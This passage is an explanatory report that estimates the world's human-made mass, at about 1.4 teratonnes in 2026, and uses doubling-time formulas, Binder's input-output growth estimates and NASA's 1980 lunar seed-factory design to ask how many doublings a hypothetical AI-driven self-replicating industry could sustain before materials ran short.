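# Human-made mass and the material limits on self-replicating industry

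## Self-replicating industry and the question of materials

A self-replicating industry is a set of mines, smelters, factories, power plants and robots that together can make all their own parts without human labour. No such industry exists. If someone built one, it could build a copy of itself, the two could build two more, and the total would keep doubling for as long as materials and energy lasted. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence discuss the idea because AI might supply workers, the one input that factories have never been able to make.

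How long materials would last depends largely on mass. By about 2020, the buildings, roads, machines and other solid objects in use weighed as much as all living things would without their water. This human-made mass, also called anthropogenic mass, has doubled roughly every twenty years, while a self-replicating industry might double every year.

### What it is that copies itself

Such an industry copies itself as a whole, though no single machine in it makes a copy of itself. A furnace makes steel, a machine tool cuts the steel into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more furnaces, machine tools and robots. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a summer study on robots in space, repeats a common objection that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. That is true, but cars are the industry's product, not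 its machinery. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote George Friedman's reply that all the factories of the United States taken together must be able to make more factories, or there would be no factories.

Friedman's example shows that an industrial system can supply itself with matter and energy. But that system includes millions of human workers, so the example doesn't show whether machines could run all of it. That depends on what AI can do.

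In engineering, closure is the share of its own parts or materials that a system can supply. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to full closure for cars, turning ore, coal and rubber into finished cars, but it couldn't supply everything needed to build another River Rouge. The 1980 study that NASA published described a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would grow and copy itself from local soil, and much of the work went into finding gaps in closure. Filling a gap takes an extra machine, whose own parts may create new gaps. According to Freitas and Merkle, early studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96%. They call the rest "vitamin parts": microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. At 96% closure, every 100-ton copy would still need 4 tons from outside.

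The system also has to make enough of every part, and fast enough to keep up with its own growth.

An example from a 1979 NASA workshop, which Freitas and Merkle retell, shows the attraction of copying. The task was to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of equipment. A plant that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years, while a plant that first made more plants would need less than 20. The same work would take 6,000 plants one year, and it takes fewer than thirteen doublings to get from one plant to 6,000.

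In 1995 Lackner and Wendt sketched a colony of small specialised robots that would run on desert dirt, air and sunlight and double its numbers every three to six months. As Freitas and Merkle point out, Lackner and Wendt never showed that the colony could make everything it needed. But they had a good reason for building it mostly from common elements. To get enough of a scarce element, the colony would have to process far more dirt than ends up in its machines, which would use more energy and slow its growth.

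Today's robots are far from replicating themselves. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) start from about 10,000 humanoid robots in the world in 2025, all built in factories that people run. They distinguish growth from such factories from a hypothetical kind in which robots help build robots. They derive a threshold for the hypothetical kind, which sustains itself only if robots produce new robots faster than old ones retire. If 200 of a thousand robots wear out each year, for example, the thousand must build more than 200 a year. No production data exist yet for robots built by robots, so any date for crossing the threshold is a guess.

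### Why a doubling might take about a year

Ordinary economies grow slowly because nobody can manufacture workers (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). A country that doubled its factories would have no one to staff the new ones, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, would change this if it could also operate robots, because factories could then produce labour.

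If industrial output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. Binder worries that a state that no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers may stop listening to them.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to change industry in stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, after which factories, robots and machines could copy themselves about once a year. Manufacturing at very small scales may follow much later. The one-year figure assumes present-day physical technology and AI that has already automated all cognitive work.

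Two methods give a figure of that size. One compares the value that industry adds each year with the capital it already owns. Value added is what a firm's output is worth minus the materials and services that went into it. If labour costs nothing, the firm can turn nearly all of that value into new capital. Suppose, in round numbers, that an industry owns $100 billion of buildings and machines and has $70 billion a year left over after repairs. If it reinvests everything, and the new machines also produce goods, its capital doubles in about a year. This method ignores what kind of goods an industry makes, which is a weakness because sofas, for example, can't be used as lathes.

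Binder addresses that difficulty with input-output tables, the government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. In a longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder takes the tables for about 400 American industries and adds the equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. Binder then calculates the fastest steady growth the industries can sustain together if they reinvest all their output, which economists call the Von Neumann growth rate. If labour is free and plants run as they do now, the rate is 0.61 a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years.

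The other route compares the value of a robot's work with its cost. A robot that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. At that price, a robot would take about a year to pay for itself.

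The six weeks is not a doubling time, because the $30 wage depends on workers being scarce and would fall as robots multiplied. A robot also needs a workshop, tools and steel before it can earn anything. Binder's figures suggest that these inputs matter more than the robot does, since including the cost of robots and computers, instead of treating labour as free, lowers the growth rate only from 0.61 to 0.56.

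Other costs slow growth further. If plants ran around the clock, as in wartime, free labour would allow a growth rate of 0.85 a year. After Binder accounts for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive mining and fuel, and construction delays, the rate falls to 0.59, which means doubling every fourteen months. If people also consume a good part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. These rates assume an economy already arranged for growth. Reaching that point would take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools used to make them.

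A doubling time of about a year is a reasonable central estimate for a fully automated industry using today's methods, though nobody has tested it. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doublings as fast as once a week, and the limits that natural resources might set.

All of these estimates are in dollars, and the tonnes of material mined per dollar of output would change with the mix of goods. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery together make up about 37% of output, compared with about 6% today. Such an economy would probably need more steel and concrete per dollar than today's.

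### Three ways for the doubling to stop

Self-replicating industry could run out of accessible minerals. This is the limit most people think of first, and it depends on how much of each element the crust holds in extractable form.

Mining and processing could also fail to keep up with demand, even with plenty of ore left in the ground, because mines and smelters take years to build. S&P Global warns that humanoid robots could face significant delays in the 2030s because mining capacity for their raw materials may lag behind. The world produced less than 30 million tonnes of copper, lithium, nickel and cobalt combined in 2024, and robots compete for those metals with electric cars and wind turbines. This kind of shortage delays growth, but building more mines can end it.

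Every tonne of metal also takes energy to dig, crush, smelt and shape, and some researchers expect energy to run short before raw materials do.

### What counts as a limit

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the copper now in use, while a flow is an amount per year, such as the copper mined last year. A mineral can have several stocks of different sizes, and the result of a calculation depends heavily on which one is used.

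The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in or on the crust that people can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part of known deposits that people could extract profitably today. The agency compares reserves to a company's working inventory. Drilling costs money, so firms confirm only as much ore as their business needs. Reserves also change with price, taxes and demand.

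Copper shows that reserves can be a poor guide to how much of a metal can be mined. In 1970 the world had copper reserves of about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times as much, yet reserves in 2024 stood at 980 million. The 1970 estimate of all copper resources, discovered and undiscovered, was also too low. Geologists put the total at 1.6 billion tonnes, but production since then plus today's reserves already adds up to about 1.7 billion.

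The largest possible limit on the supply of an element is the total amount in the crust down to a given depth. This is the element's crustal abundance, meaning its average concentration across the whole crust, multiplied by the mass of the crust to that depth. The total doesn't depend on prices or drilling budgets. However, nearly all of it is in ordinary rock, which the USGS excludes from resources and classes as "other occurrences". Reserves are too small a limit for a long forecast, and the crustal total is too large unless someone can say what it costs to mine ordinary rock.

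### Two formulas

Start with how many doublings are left. A stock $S$ that doubles $n$ times becomes $S \times 2^n$. Set that equal to the limit $L$, the largest stock that the minerals could ever supply (counting what is already in use), and solve for $n$:

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{L}{S}\right)$$

With 1 gigatonne in use (a billion tonnes, written Gt) and a limit of 8 Gt, the answer is three doublings: 2, 4, 8.

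If the limit were a thousand times larger, 8,000 Gt, the number of possible doublings would rise only from three to thirteen, because ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024. Those ten extra doublings would take two centuries for a stock that doubles every twenty years, and ten years for one that doubles every year. Rough data are therefore tolerable, since an error of a factor of two in the limit changes the result by only one doubling. Growth also reaches the limit with little warning, since an industry that doubles every year has only one year left once it has used half its limit.

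The other formula gives the flow that a doubling time demands. A stock growing at a steady rate $g$ is $S e^{gt}$ after $t$ years. It has doubled when $e^{gT} = 2$, so $g = \ln 2 / T$, where $T$ is the doubling time and $\ln 2$ is about 0.693. (This is how a growth rate of 0.61 turns into 1.1 years.) What the stock gains per year is its size times its growth rate:

$$\text{net addition} = \frac{S \ln 2}{T}$$

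For a 100 Gt stock that doubles every twenty years, the net addition is initially about 3.5 Gt a year. If the stock doubles every year, the initial rate is about 69 Gt a year, twenty times as much. That rate rises to 139 Gt a year by the end of the first year, so the stock gains 100 Gt over the year.

The formula gives net growth, so it leaves out the material needed to replace things that wear out. If 2 Gt of the 100 Gt wore out each year, the slow case would need 5.5 Gt of new material rather than 3.5 Gt. In the fast case, the same 2 Gt would make little difference.

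A real-world estimate starts with the human-made mass now in use and how much of it a self-replicating industry would have to double. The next step is to apply the first formula, using the amount of each material in the crust, and then to allow for ore that gets poorer and for common metals that can replace scarce ones. The second formula shows whether mines and building sites could expand fast enough. The last step is to compare the energy required with the energy available.

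## Measuring human-made mass

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020), by a team at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, estimates the mass of human-made objects and of all living things from 1900 onwards. By its estimates, the two masses became equal in 2020, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes (1.1 teratonnes, written Tt). The team wanted to measure the human effect on nature. Studying how far industry can grow requires only the mass of objects, but it requires up-to-date figures, and the measurements behind the paper's estimates of that mass end in 2015.

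### What the figure includes

"Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass" defines human-made mass as the mass of inanimate solid objects that people have made and have not yet demolished or taken out of service. Motorways and spoons both count. People, cattle and standing wheat count as living biomass, but timber becomes human-made mass once someone builds it into a house. An abandoned building counts as waste even while it still stands. All the weights exclude water, including the water that binds chemically into concrete as it sets.

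The team sorted the objects into six groups, which together cover more than 98% of the materials in use by mass. The aggregates group includes only the gravel and sand used as bedding under roads and buildings; gravel inside concrete counts as concrete. Visual Capitalist reprints the breakdown in gigatonnes. The last column is calculated from those figures with the doubling formula.

| Material | 1900 | 1940 | 1980 | 2020 | Doubling time, 1980–2020 |
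|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 2 | 10 | 86 | 549 | 15 years |
| Aggregates | 17 | 30 | 135 | 386 | 26 years |
| Bricks | 11 | 16 | 28 | 92 | 23 years |
| Asphalt | 0 | 1 | 22 | 65 | 26 years |
| Metals | 1 | 3 | 13 | 39 | 25 years |
| Other (wood, paper, glass, plastic) | 4 | 6 | 11 | 23 | 38 years |
| Total | 35 | 66 | 295 | 1,154 | 20 years |

Concrete and loose gravel make up four-fifths of human-made mass, and metals about 3%. Concrete also accounts for more than half of the mass added since 1980. Excluding concrete, human-made mass has doubled every 26 years, compared with every 20 years when concrete is included.

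### Adding up what went in

In *From resource extraction to outflows of wastes and emissions*, Krausmann, Lauk and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the world's stock of human-made mass year by year, using production statistics rather than direct measurement. The Weizmann team later used their series.

Krausmann and colleagues start with records of about 150 materials that people extract, and exclude whatever people use up within a year or so, mainly food, animal feed and fuel. The rest, minus processing losses, goes into things that last. They assign a range of lifetimes to the concrete, steel or timber added each year, and use a computer model to estimate how much goes out of use annually. Some of this retired material is recycled back into the stock. The stock in any year is everything that has been added and not yet removed. For example, if builders poured 10 Gt of concrete in 1975 and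 had torn down a tenth of it by 2015, the 2015 total would include the remaining 9 Gt.

Human-made mass totalled 961 Gt in 2015, of which 33 Gt was metal. It grew by a net 31 Gt that year, or roughly 80 kilograms a week for every person alive.

The balance relies on assumed lifetimes and on figures for loose sand and gravel, which are even less reliable because most earlier accounts counted only the gravel that goes into concrete and asphalt. Krausmann and colleagues estimated the missing material using coefficients for how much bedding a road or building needs, which added 6 Gt a year by 2015. Aggregates are a third of the stock, so an error in estimating them can noticeably change the total. Krausmann and colleagues put the uncertainty of the total at between 10 and 18%, depending on the year.

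The estimate for 1900 is rougher still. Researchers arrived at 35 Gt by adding up material flows from 1820 onwards, which leaves out everything built earlier, such as medieval cathedrals. Elhacham and colleagues argue that this older mass is negligible compared with what came later. That must be true for the 2020 total, but the omission could affect the growth rate over the whole period. If the true figure for 1900 were 70 Gt, the stock would have doubled four times by 2020 instead of five.

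### The living half of the comparison

Plants make up about 90% of living mass. The Weizmann team estimated that they contained 0.45 Tt of carbon in 2010 by averaging seven global vegetation maps, which other researchers had made from forest inventories or satellite measurements. To follow the changes between 1990 and 2017, the team averaged estimates based on inventories and satellite data with estimates from 15 computer models that simulate how vegetation responds to climate, carbon dioxide and land use. For the years before 1990, they had only the models. They assumed that the mass of all other life, mostly bacteria and fungi, stayed constant throughout.

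A tonne of carbon corresponds to about 2.25 tonnes of dry living matter, so plants have a dry mass of about 1.0 Tt and all life about 1.1 Tt.

The team put the uncertainty at 16% for living mass and 6% for objects. These are standard deviations, so the true value should lie within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. To estimate the uncertainty in the date, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value for each uncertain quantity from within its range, calculated the year in which the curves would cross, and repeated this 10,000 times. The resulting years had a standard deviation of six years, which is the "± 6" in "2020 ± 6".

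A rough calculation gives the same answer. An error of 16% in 1,100 Gt of biomass is 176 Gt, and an error of 6% in the same amount of human-made mass is 66 Gt. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 190 Gt (the square root of the sum of their squares), or a little over six years of building at 30 Gt a year. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of plant mass.

### A date that moves with the definition

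Elhacham and colleagues also calculated when the curves would cross if they counted discarded objects or included the water in living things, and they tested alternative definitions in the supplement.

| What the comparison includes | Year the curves cross |
|---|---|
| Objects in use, against dry living mass (the main result) | 2020 ± 6 |
| Objects in use plus everything discarded since 1900 | 2013 ± 5 |
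| Objects in use, against living mass with its water | 2037 ± 10 |
| Objects in use plus discards, against living mass with its water | 2031 ± 9 |
| Crops and farm trees moved to the human side | 2014 |
| Carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, counted as human-made | 1996 |
| Earthworks, dredging and mine waste, counted as human-made | 1975 |

Counting people or livestock as human-made mass instead of living mass barely changes the comparison, since humanity is about 0.01% of living mass. Leaving out timber and paper also makes little difference.

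Human-made mass is several times larger if it includes all the earthworks and mine waste since 1900. Earthworks are the soil that builders dig out for foundations and roads, and much mine waste is overburden, the rock that miners strip away to reach coal or ore. Chure, Banks and colleagues (2021) estimate in *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* that people now move at least 250 Gt of earth a year, including soil that washes off farmland. That is more than 15 times what rivers carry and about eight times the net annual addition to objects in use.

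It is right to leave spoil heaps out of human-made mass when estimating what a self-replicating industry would need to copy, because they do no work. The industry would still need machines to do the digging, and the amount of digging grows as ore gets poorer.

The crossing itself also marks no physical limit, since living mass serves only as a comparison. Apart from a little wood and paper, human-made objects come from rock and minerals, which are vastly more abundant than living matter. People have halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began, from about 2 Tt to 1 Tt, but mainly by clearing and managing land, and hardly any of that mass ended up in buildings. If human-made mass passed 2.2 Tt, the weight of all life including its water, that would not mean builders were running short of stone.

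### Is it really twenty years?

The twenty-year doubling time needs some checking because the rest of the estimate uses it as the slow case. Human-made mass grew from 35 Gt to 1,154 Gt over 120 years, a factor of 33, or just over five doublings. That is about 24 years per doubling.

Human-made mass grew much faster after 1940 than before. From 1900 to 1940, which included a world war and a depression, it grew so slowly that doubling would have taken about 44 years. It then doubled every 18 or 19 years from 1940 to 1980, and every 20 years from 1980 to 2020. Growth peaked after the Second World War at over 5% a year, fast enough to double the stock in less than 14 years. Doubling "roughly every twenty years" therefore fairly describes the years since 1940, but is too fast for the whole period since 1900.

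Krausmann and colleagues found that net additions rose from 19 Gt a year in 2002 to 31 Gt in 2015, and that 40% of everything added since 1900 was added in those 13 years. China was the main reason, accounting for 61% of the gross growth in the world's use of materials between 2002 and 2010.

They also found that the stock has grown at about the same pace as the world economy. This gives some support for applying growth rates measured in dollars, such as Binder's, to tonnes, but the support is weak because it comes from an economy that builds mostly houses and roads.

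### The years after 2015

Elhacham and colleagues had no mass data for the years after 2015, so they assumed that the stock kept growing exponentially at the rate of the last five years of data. An increase from 961 Gt in 2015 to 1,154 Gt in 2020 is growth of about 3.7% a year, which by 2020 adds 42 Gt a year.

The last measured figure for net additions was 31 Gt, lower than the year before because the world had made less cement. If net additions had stayed at 31 Gt, the stock in 2020 would have been about 1,116 Gt, only 3% less than the extrapolated figure, and the crossing would have come less than a year later. The extrapolation therefore has little effect on the headline result.

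Forecasts depend on whether annual additions hold steady or keep growing. With steady additions of 31 Gt a year, human-made mass would pass the wet weight of life in about 2055, not 2037. The Weizmann Institute predicted more than 2 Tt by 2040 in its press release *The Mass of Human-Made Materials Now Equals the Planet's Biomass* (2020), and added that "the curve is not flattening". Steady additions would give 1.7 Tt by then. The data end in 2015, too early to tell the two curves apart, though the final year was, if anything, closer to the flatter one.

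Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues (2024), in *From extraction to end-uses and waste management*, rebuilt the Vienna model country by country, for 177 countries and 23 raw materials. They found 1,093 Gt in use in 2016, nearly all of it in buildings, roads and other structures. That is 10% more than the roughly 992 Gt implied by the older series. The increase reflects a different, perhaps better, count and is not evidence of faster growth. If the new figure is correct, human-made mass equalled the mass of living things in about 2016, well within the original estimate's margin of error. Wiedenhofer and colleagues warn that the data on sand and gravel are still poor.

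Their series ends in 2016, so it is little help in judging pace. Research published since then still relies on data from the same years. Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, used the stocks of 2015 and the construction rates of 2005 to 2016 to calculate that the world could build enough for everyone's basic needs by 2030 if it built nothing else.

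Indirect evidence suggests that growth has slowed. Plank (2022) found that gross additions, the new material added to the stock before subtracting demolition, were growing more slowly than before. In high-income countries, they had fallen considerably since the 2008 financial crisis.

More recent extraction figures allow a rough estimate of current net additions to the stock. According to Down To Earth's *UNEA-6*, a news report on the UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, people extracted about 100 Gt of materials in 2020, and the latest total is 106 Gt. Extraction has therefore grown by perhaps 1.5% a year, compared with 3.3% a year between 2002 and 2015. In 2015, about 35% of the extracted material (31 of 89 Gt) became a net addition to the stock. If that share is still the same, net additions are now about 37 Gt a year.

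By the second formula, a stock of 1.3 to 1.4 Tt with a net addition of 37 Gt a year doubles in about 24 to 26 years. To double in twenty, the world would now have to be adding nearly 50 Gt a year. Even 37 Gt may be too high, because China's building boom has ended and its output of cement, which binds gravel into concrete, the fastest-growing part of the stock, has been falling.

Human-made mass now probably takes somewhat longer than twenty years to double, though this estimate combines several rough figures. Twenty years is still a convenient round number for the slow case, but it fits the late twentieth century better than the 2020s.

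### Counting the objects instead

All of these totals come from one family of models, so it would help to check them another way, most obviously by counting objects and multiplying by what each weighs.

*Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, a McGill University master's thesis (Matitia, 2022), tried this for 23 classes of object, from roads to tableware. For railways, for example, Matitia collected the length of the network in 132 countries, allowed for double track, and multiplied by 117.7 tonnes of steel per kilometre. The 23 classes totalled 699 Gt. The material accounts give 1,060 Gt for the same nine materials (Matitia left out bricks), so the inventory accounted for 66% of the expected mass, plus or minus 33 percentage points.

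Most of the missing mass is concrete (291 Gt). Matitia thinks it sits in places with poor records, such as factories, harbours, bridges and storage facilities. That is plausible, but the accounts may instead have overestimated concrete, and the inventory can't rule that out.

The totals for metals were much closer. Matitia found 30 Gt of iron and steel against an expected 35 Gt, and slightly more copper than expected. Aluminium was 60% too high, probably because the figures for aluminium in houses came mostly from rich countries. The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Matitia estimated some classes as a share of the global total and scaled older data up to 2020 with the same series that the inventory was meant to test.

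*Nested economies of scale in global city mass* (Huang and Lu, 2025) estimates the combined mass of more than 3,000 cities at 324 Gt, using maps of building volume and paved surfaces. The estimate leaves out villages, small towns and the roads between cities, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the global total.

Their paper also presents a projection as fact. It gives the built mass per person "today" as 205 tonnes, citing the extrapolated Weizmann series. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that comes to 1.6 Tt, which the extrapolated curve doesn't reach until about 2030.

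Such disagreement is normal in the field. REMASS's *Quantifying material stocks in long lived products* (2025) reviewed 32 recent publications and found substantial discrepancies between estimates of the same stocks, whether for a city, a country or the world. It attributes them to differences in methods, data quality, system boundaries and definitions.

### A stock figure for 2026

The estimate requires one figure for the present stock. That figure can be extrapolated from the last two measured stocks by assuming either that net additions stayed at 31 Gt a year or that the stock kept doubling every twenty years.

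| Starting point | Stock in 2026 if additions stayed at 31 Gt a year | Stock in 2026 if it kept doubling every twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Krausmann and colleagues, 961 Gt in 2015 | 1,300 Gt | 1,410 Gt |
| Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 1,093 Gt in 2016 | 1,400 Gt | 1,550 Gt |

Extraction figures suggest growth between the two columns, so a reasonable central value is 1.4 Tt, about a quarter more than the well-known 1.1 Tt for 2020. Allowing another 10% either way for errors in the starting stocks gives a range of 1.2 to 1.7 Tt.

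The ends of this range are only half a doubling apart. The uncertainty in today's mass therefore changes the number of doublings still possible by about a quarter of a doubling in either direction. That is five years in the slow case, where the stock doubles every 20 years, and three months for an industry that doubles every year.

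## Choosing what has to double

An industry of robots wouldn't need to copy most of what people have built. More than half of human-made mass is in houses and roads, and nearly all of that is concrete, gravel and brick. The number of doublings left therefore depends on how much of today's 1.4 Tt has to double.

### Mass by use

The 177-country count that found 1,093 Gt in use in 2016 also sorted that mass by purpose.

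| Use | Mass in 2016 (Gt) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 313 | 29% |
| Residential buildings | 290 | 27% |
| Other civil engineering | 243 | 22% |
| Non-residential buildings | 234 | 21% |
| Machinery, vehicles and short-lived products | 13 | 1% |

Machines, vehicles and short-lived products together make up about 1% of the world's human-made mass. The same share of the 2026 stock would be 17 Gt. Some of that is family cars and household goods, so 14 Gt, a hundredth of the total, is a reasonable round estimate for equipment that produces things, though it may still be too high.

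Equipment also needs buildings. The 234 Gt of non-residential buildings includes shops, schools and offices as well as factories. Matitia separates objects that speed up an activity from those that change people's surroundings, usually for comfort. A robot industry could leave out nearly everything that exists for comfort.

A self-replicating industry would have to include power plants and grids. *Global electricity infrastructures* (Kalt, Haas and colleagues, 2021) combines national statistics with map data to estimate what the world's power system contains. In 2017 it had 4.7 million kilometres of transmission circuits and about 100 million kilometres of distribution lines. Power plants hold about half of the system's iron and steel, and grids hold most of the rest. Hydroelectric plants hold most of the concrete, but there would be little reason for robots to copy them. Wind turbines supply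 about 4.5% of the world's electricity but contain nearly 10% of the system's iron and steel, so an industry that ran on wind would need more iron and steel per unit of electricity than today's mix of power plants.

Even so, they would weigh little compared with houses and roads. According to *Material Limits Impact Infrastructure Plans*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, 9 terawatts (TW) of new wind turbines would take more than 3 Gt of concrete and 1.2 Gt of metals. If the turbines averaged a third of their rated output, they would deliver 3 TW, nearly as much electricity as the world generates now. The lines would weigh much less. *Metal requirements for building electrical grid systems* gives 0.06 to 0.18 Gt of copper, steel and aluminium for the grids that new wind and large solar farms will need by 2050. A wind-powered electricity supply on today's scale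 would therefore weigh roughly 5 Gt, excluding local distribution lines, or about a third of a percent of human-made mass.

Estimates of mass by use are less certain than estimates of the total. Streeck (2022) compared several estimates for houses, other buildings and the power sector in the United States and Canada, and found that their totals differed by up to a factor of three even where the studies meant to cover the same things. A threefold error changes the number of doublings by about 1.6.

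### What the fastest-growing economy makes

Binder's input-output model offers another way to decide what has to double. It calculates which industries an economy would need if it did nothing but expand. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares that economy with the current US economy.

| Sector | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
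| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six largest sectors in this economy make up 62% of output, compared with 10% today. Machinery's share grows sixteenfold and that of primary metals elevenfold, while consumer goods and most services shrink or vanish. Mining stays at about 1% of output. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, since they are based on today's prices, which such an economy would disrupt.

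Buildings and other structures account for roughly half the value of the capital in this economy, and since concrete is cheap per tonne, they must account for well over half its mass. Equipment alone is therefore too small a starting mass. Wind turbines can be used to estimate the mass of the structures roughly, because they use about 2.6 tonnes of concrete for every tonne of metal. At that ratio across the whole industry, 14 Gt of equipment would come with 36 Gt of concrete, for a total of 50 Gt. This is a guess based on one kind of machine, but it is probably closer to the truth than either 14 Gt or 1,400 Gt.

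A billion humanoid robots of 70 kilograms each would weigh 0.07 Gt, half a percent of the equipment figure. Reaching a billion from today's 10,000 or so would take 17 doublings, or 17 years at one doubling a year. But robots can multiply that quickly only while the plants that make their steel, motors and chips have spare capacity. After that, they can multiply only as fast as the plants do.

### Counting from a smaller start

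To compare starting masses, suppose as an example that minerals allowed a stock of 140,000 Gt, a hundred times today's. The table assumes that metals still make up the same share of the total as in 2020.

| Starting mass | Doublings to reach 1,400 Gt | Doublings to reach 140,000 Gt |
|---|---|---|
| All human-made mass, 1,400 Gt | 0 | 6.6 |
| All metals in use, 47 Gt | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| Productive equipment, 14 Gt | 6.6 | 13.3 |

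Equipment with its buildings and foundations, at 50 Gt, gives almost the same number of doublings as metals. Starting with a hundredth of the mass of everything people have built adds 6.6 doublings, because $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. After those doublings, the new industry weighs as much as the existing stock and has 6.6 doublings left, as many as that stock has today. For an industry that doubles every year, the smaller start therefore adds less than seven years. In the slow case it adds no time, because the houses and roads are themselves what has been doubling every twenty years.

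Doubling the whole built world by default is a mistake, but at the fast pace it adds only a few years.

The table also does not show differences in composition. Today's 1,400 Gt contains about 47 Gt of metal, and an industry of machines would contain far more metal per tonne. If the 14 Gt of equipment is nearly all metal, it grows to 28 Gt after one doubling and 56 Gt after two, which is more than all the metal now in use. Measured in metal, starting from 14 Gt instead of 1,400 Gt therefore adds fewer than two doublings, not 6.6. The smaller start mainly reduces the need for gravel and stone, which are in no danger of running out, so doublings need to be counted separately for each material.

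### Why fast growth favours light equipment

The starting mass isn't fixed, because an industry that doubles every year would want different machines from ours.

Today a factory owner who can borrow at 5% does well to buy a machine that lasts thirty years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that in an economy that doubles every year, output grows more than a billionfold over thirty years, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its life. The steel that made it durable could have gone into more machines straight away.

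The size of the effect is easy to work out. If capital doubles in a year, a unit of output a year from now is worth half a unit today, because the owner could have put today's unit to work and had two. A machine with steady output that lasts $L$ years is then worth an amount proportional to $1 - 2^{-L}$. Compare a life of five years with one of thirty:

$$\frac{1 - 2^{-5}}{1 - 2^{-30}} \approx 0.97$$

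For a builder who doubles every year, the five-year machine is worth 97% as much as the longer-lived one, so the builder should accept the shorter life even if it saves only a tenth of the material. At 5% interest, the five-year machine would be worth only about 28% as much.

The amount of material saved depends on engineering, and Binder says it is uncertain. In Binder's model, cutting the capital per unit of output by 10 to 20% adds little wear, but deeper cuts add more, until each kind of equipment reaches a physical minimum. Binder thinks a 10% cut for all equipment is probably conservative.

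Short-lived machines would produce little scrap relative to output if a self-replicating industry grew quickly. If machines last five years and production doubles every year, the machines wearing out now were built when production was a thirty-second of its present size, so replacing them takes about 3% of output. If production doubled every twenty years instead, replacement would take 84%.

Other savings come from removing people. The largest is from offices, followed by management and administrative services, with smaller savings from things like drivers' cabs. Binder is more confident of these than of the savings from shorter asset lives. Older methods may also help, because American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill tied up less equipment per tonne of steel than a modern one but employed more people. With cheap robots to do the work,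 the older methods could be better.

### A bill of materials for the Moon

The lunar design that NASA published in 1980 is still the most detailed attempt to list what a self-copying factory contains. After landing, its 100-tonne seed unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. Chemical plants separate the soil into elements, a casting and laser-cutting shop turns these into parts, and other robots assemble the parts into machines and add them to the edge of the disc. The waste goes back into the pit.

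| Part of the seed | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Warehouse, transport vehicles, navigation beacons | 3 |
| Total | 63–146 |

Robots make up about a fifth of the 100 tonnes. The chemical plant and the solar panels weigh more, and the design needs roughly 1.7 megawatts of power.

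The 100 tonnes also exclude the factory's floor, which paving robots make by melting lunar soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. Even if the slabs were only 10 centimetres thick, a disc 120 metres across would take more than 3,000 tonnes, thirty times the mass of the seed. The floor is fairly easy to supply because its material is already on site, and much the same is true of gravel on Earth.

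The team chose the mass and the replication time rather than calculating them. They settled on 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much, and partly because some equipment doesn't shrink well. The smallest practical chemical plant of the type they wanted weighs about a tonne, and they needed two. They picked one year as a trial replication time, then checked that the masses and power needs were consistent with it. In their growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night.

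In their table, ten working years produce 512 factories if each factory builds its own copy. If all the factories work together on each new one, ten years produce about 12,000. The machines are no more productive in the second case, but each new factory starts contributing sooner.

A 100-tonne seed would have to double 34 times to match today's human-made mass. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself, which adds about three doublings. These early doublings matter for the cost of rockets but hardly affect the supply of minerals.

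### Building from ordinary soil

The Moon has no known ore mines, so the team had to ask what a factory could make from ordinary soil. Their measure was the extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process for each kilogram of product. For an element $n$ it is

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

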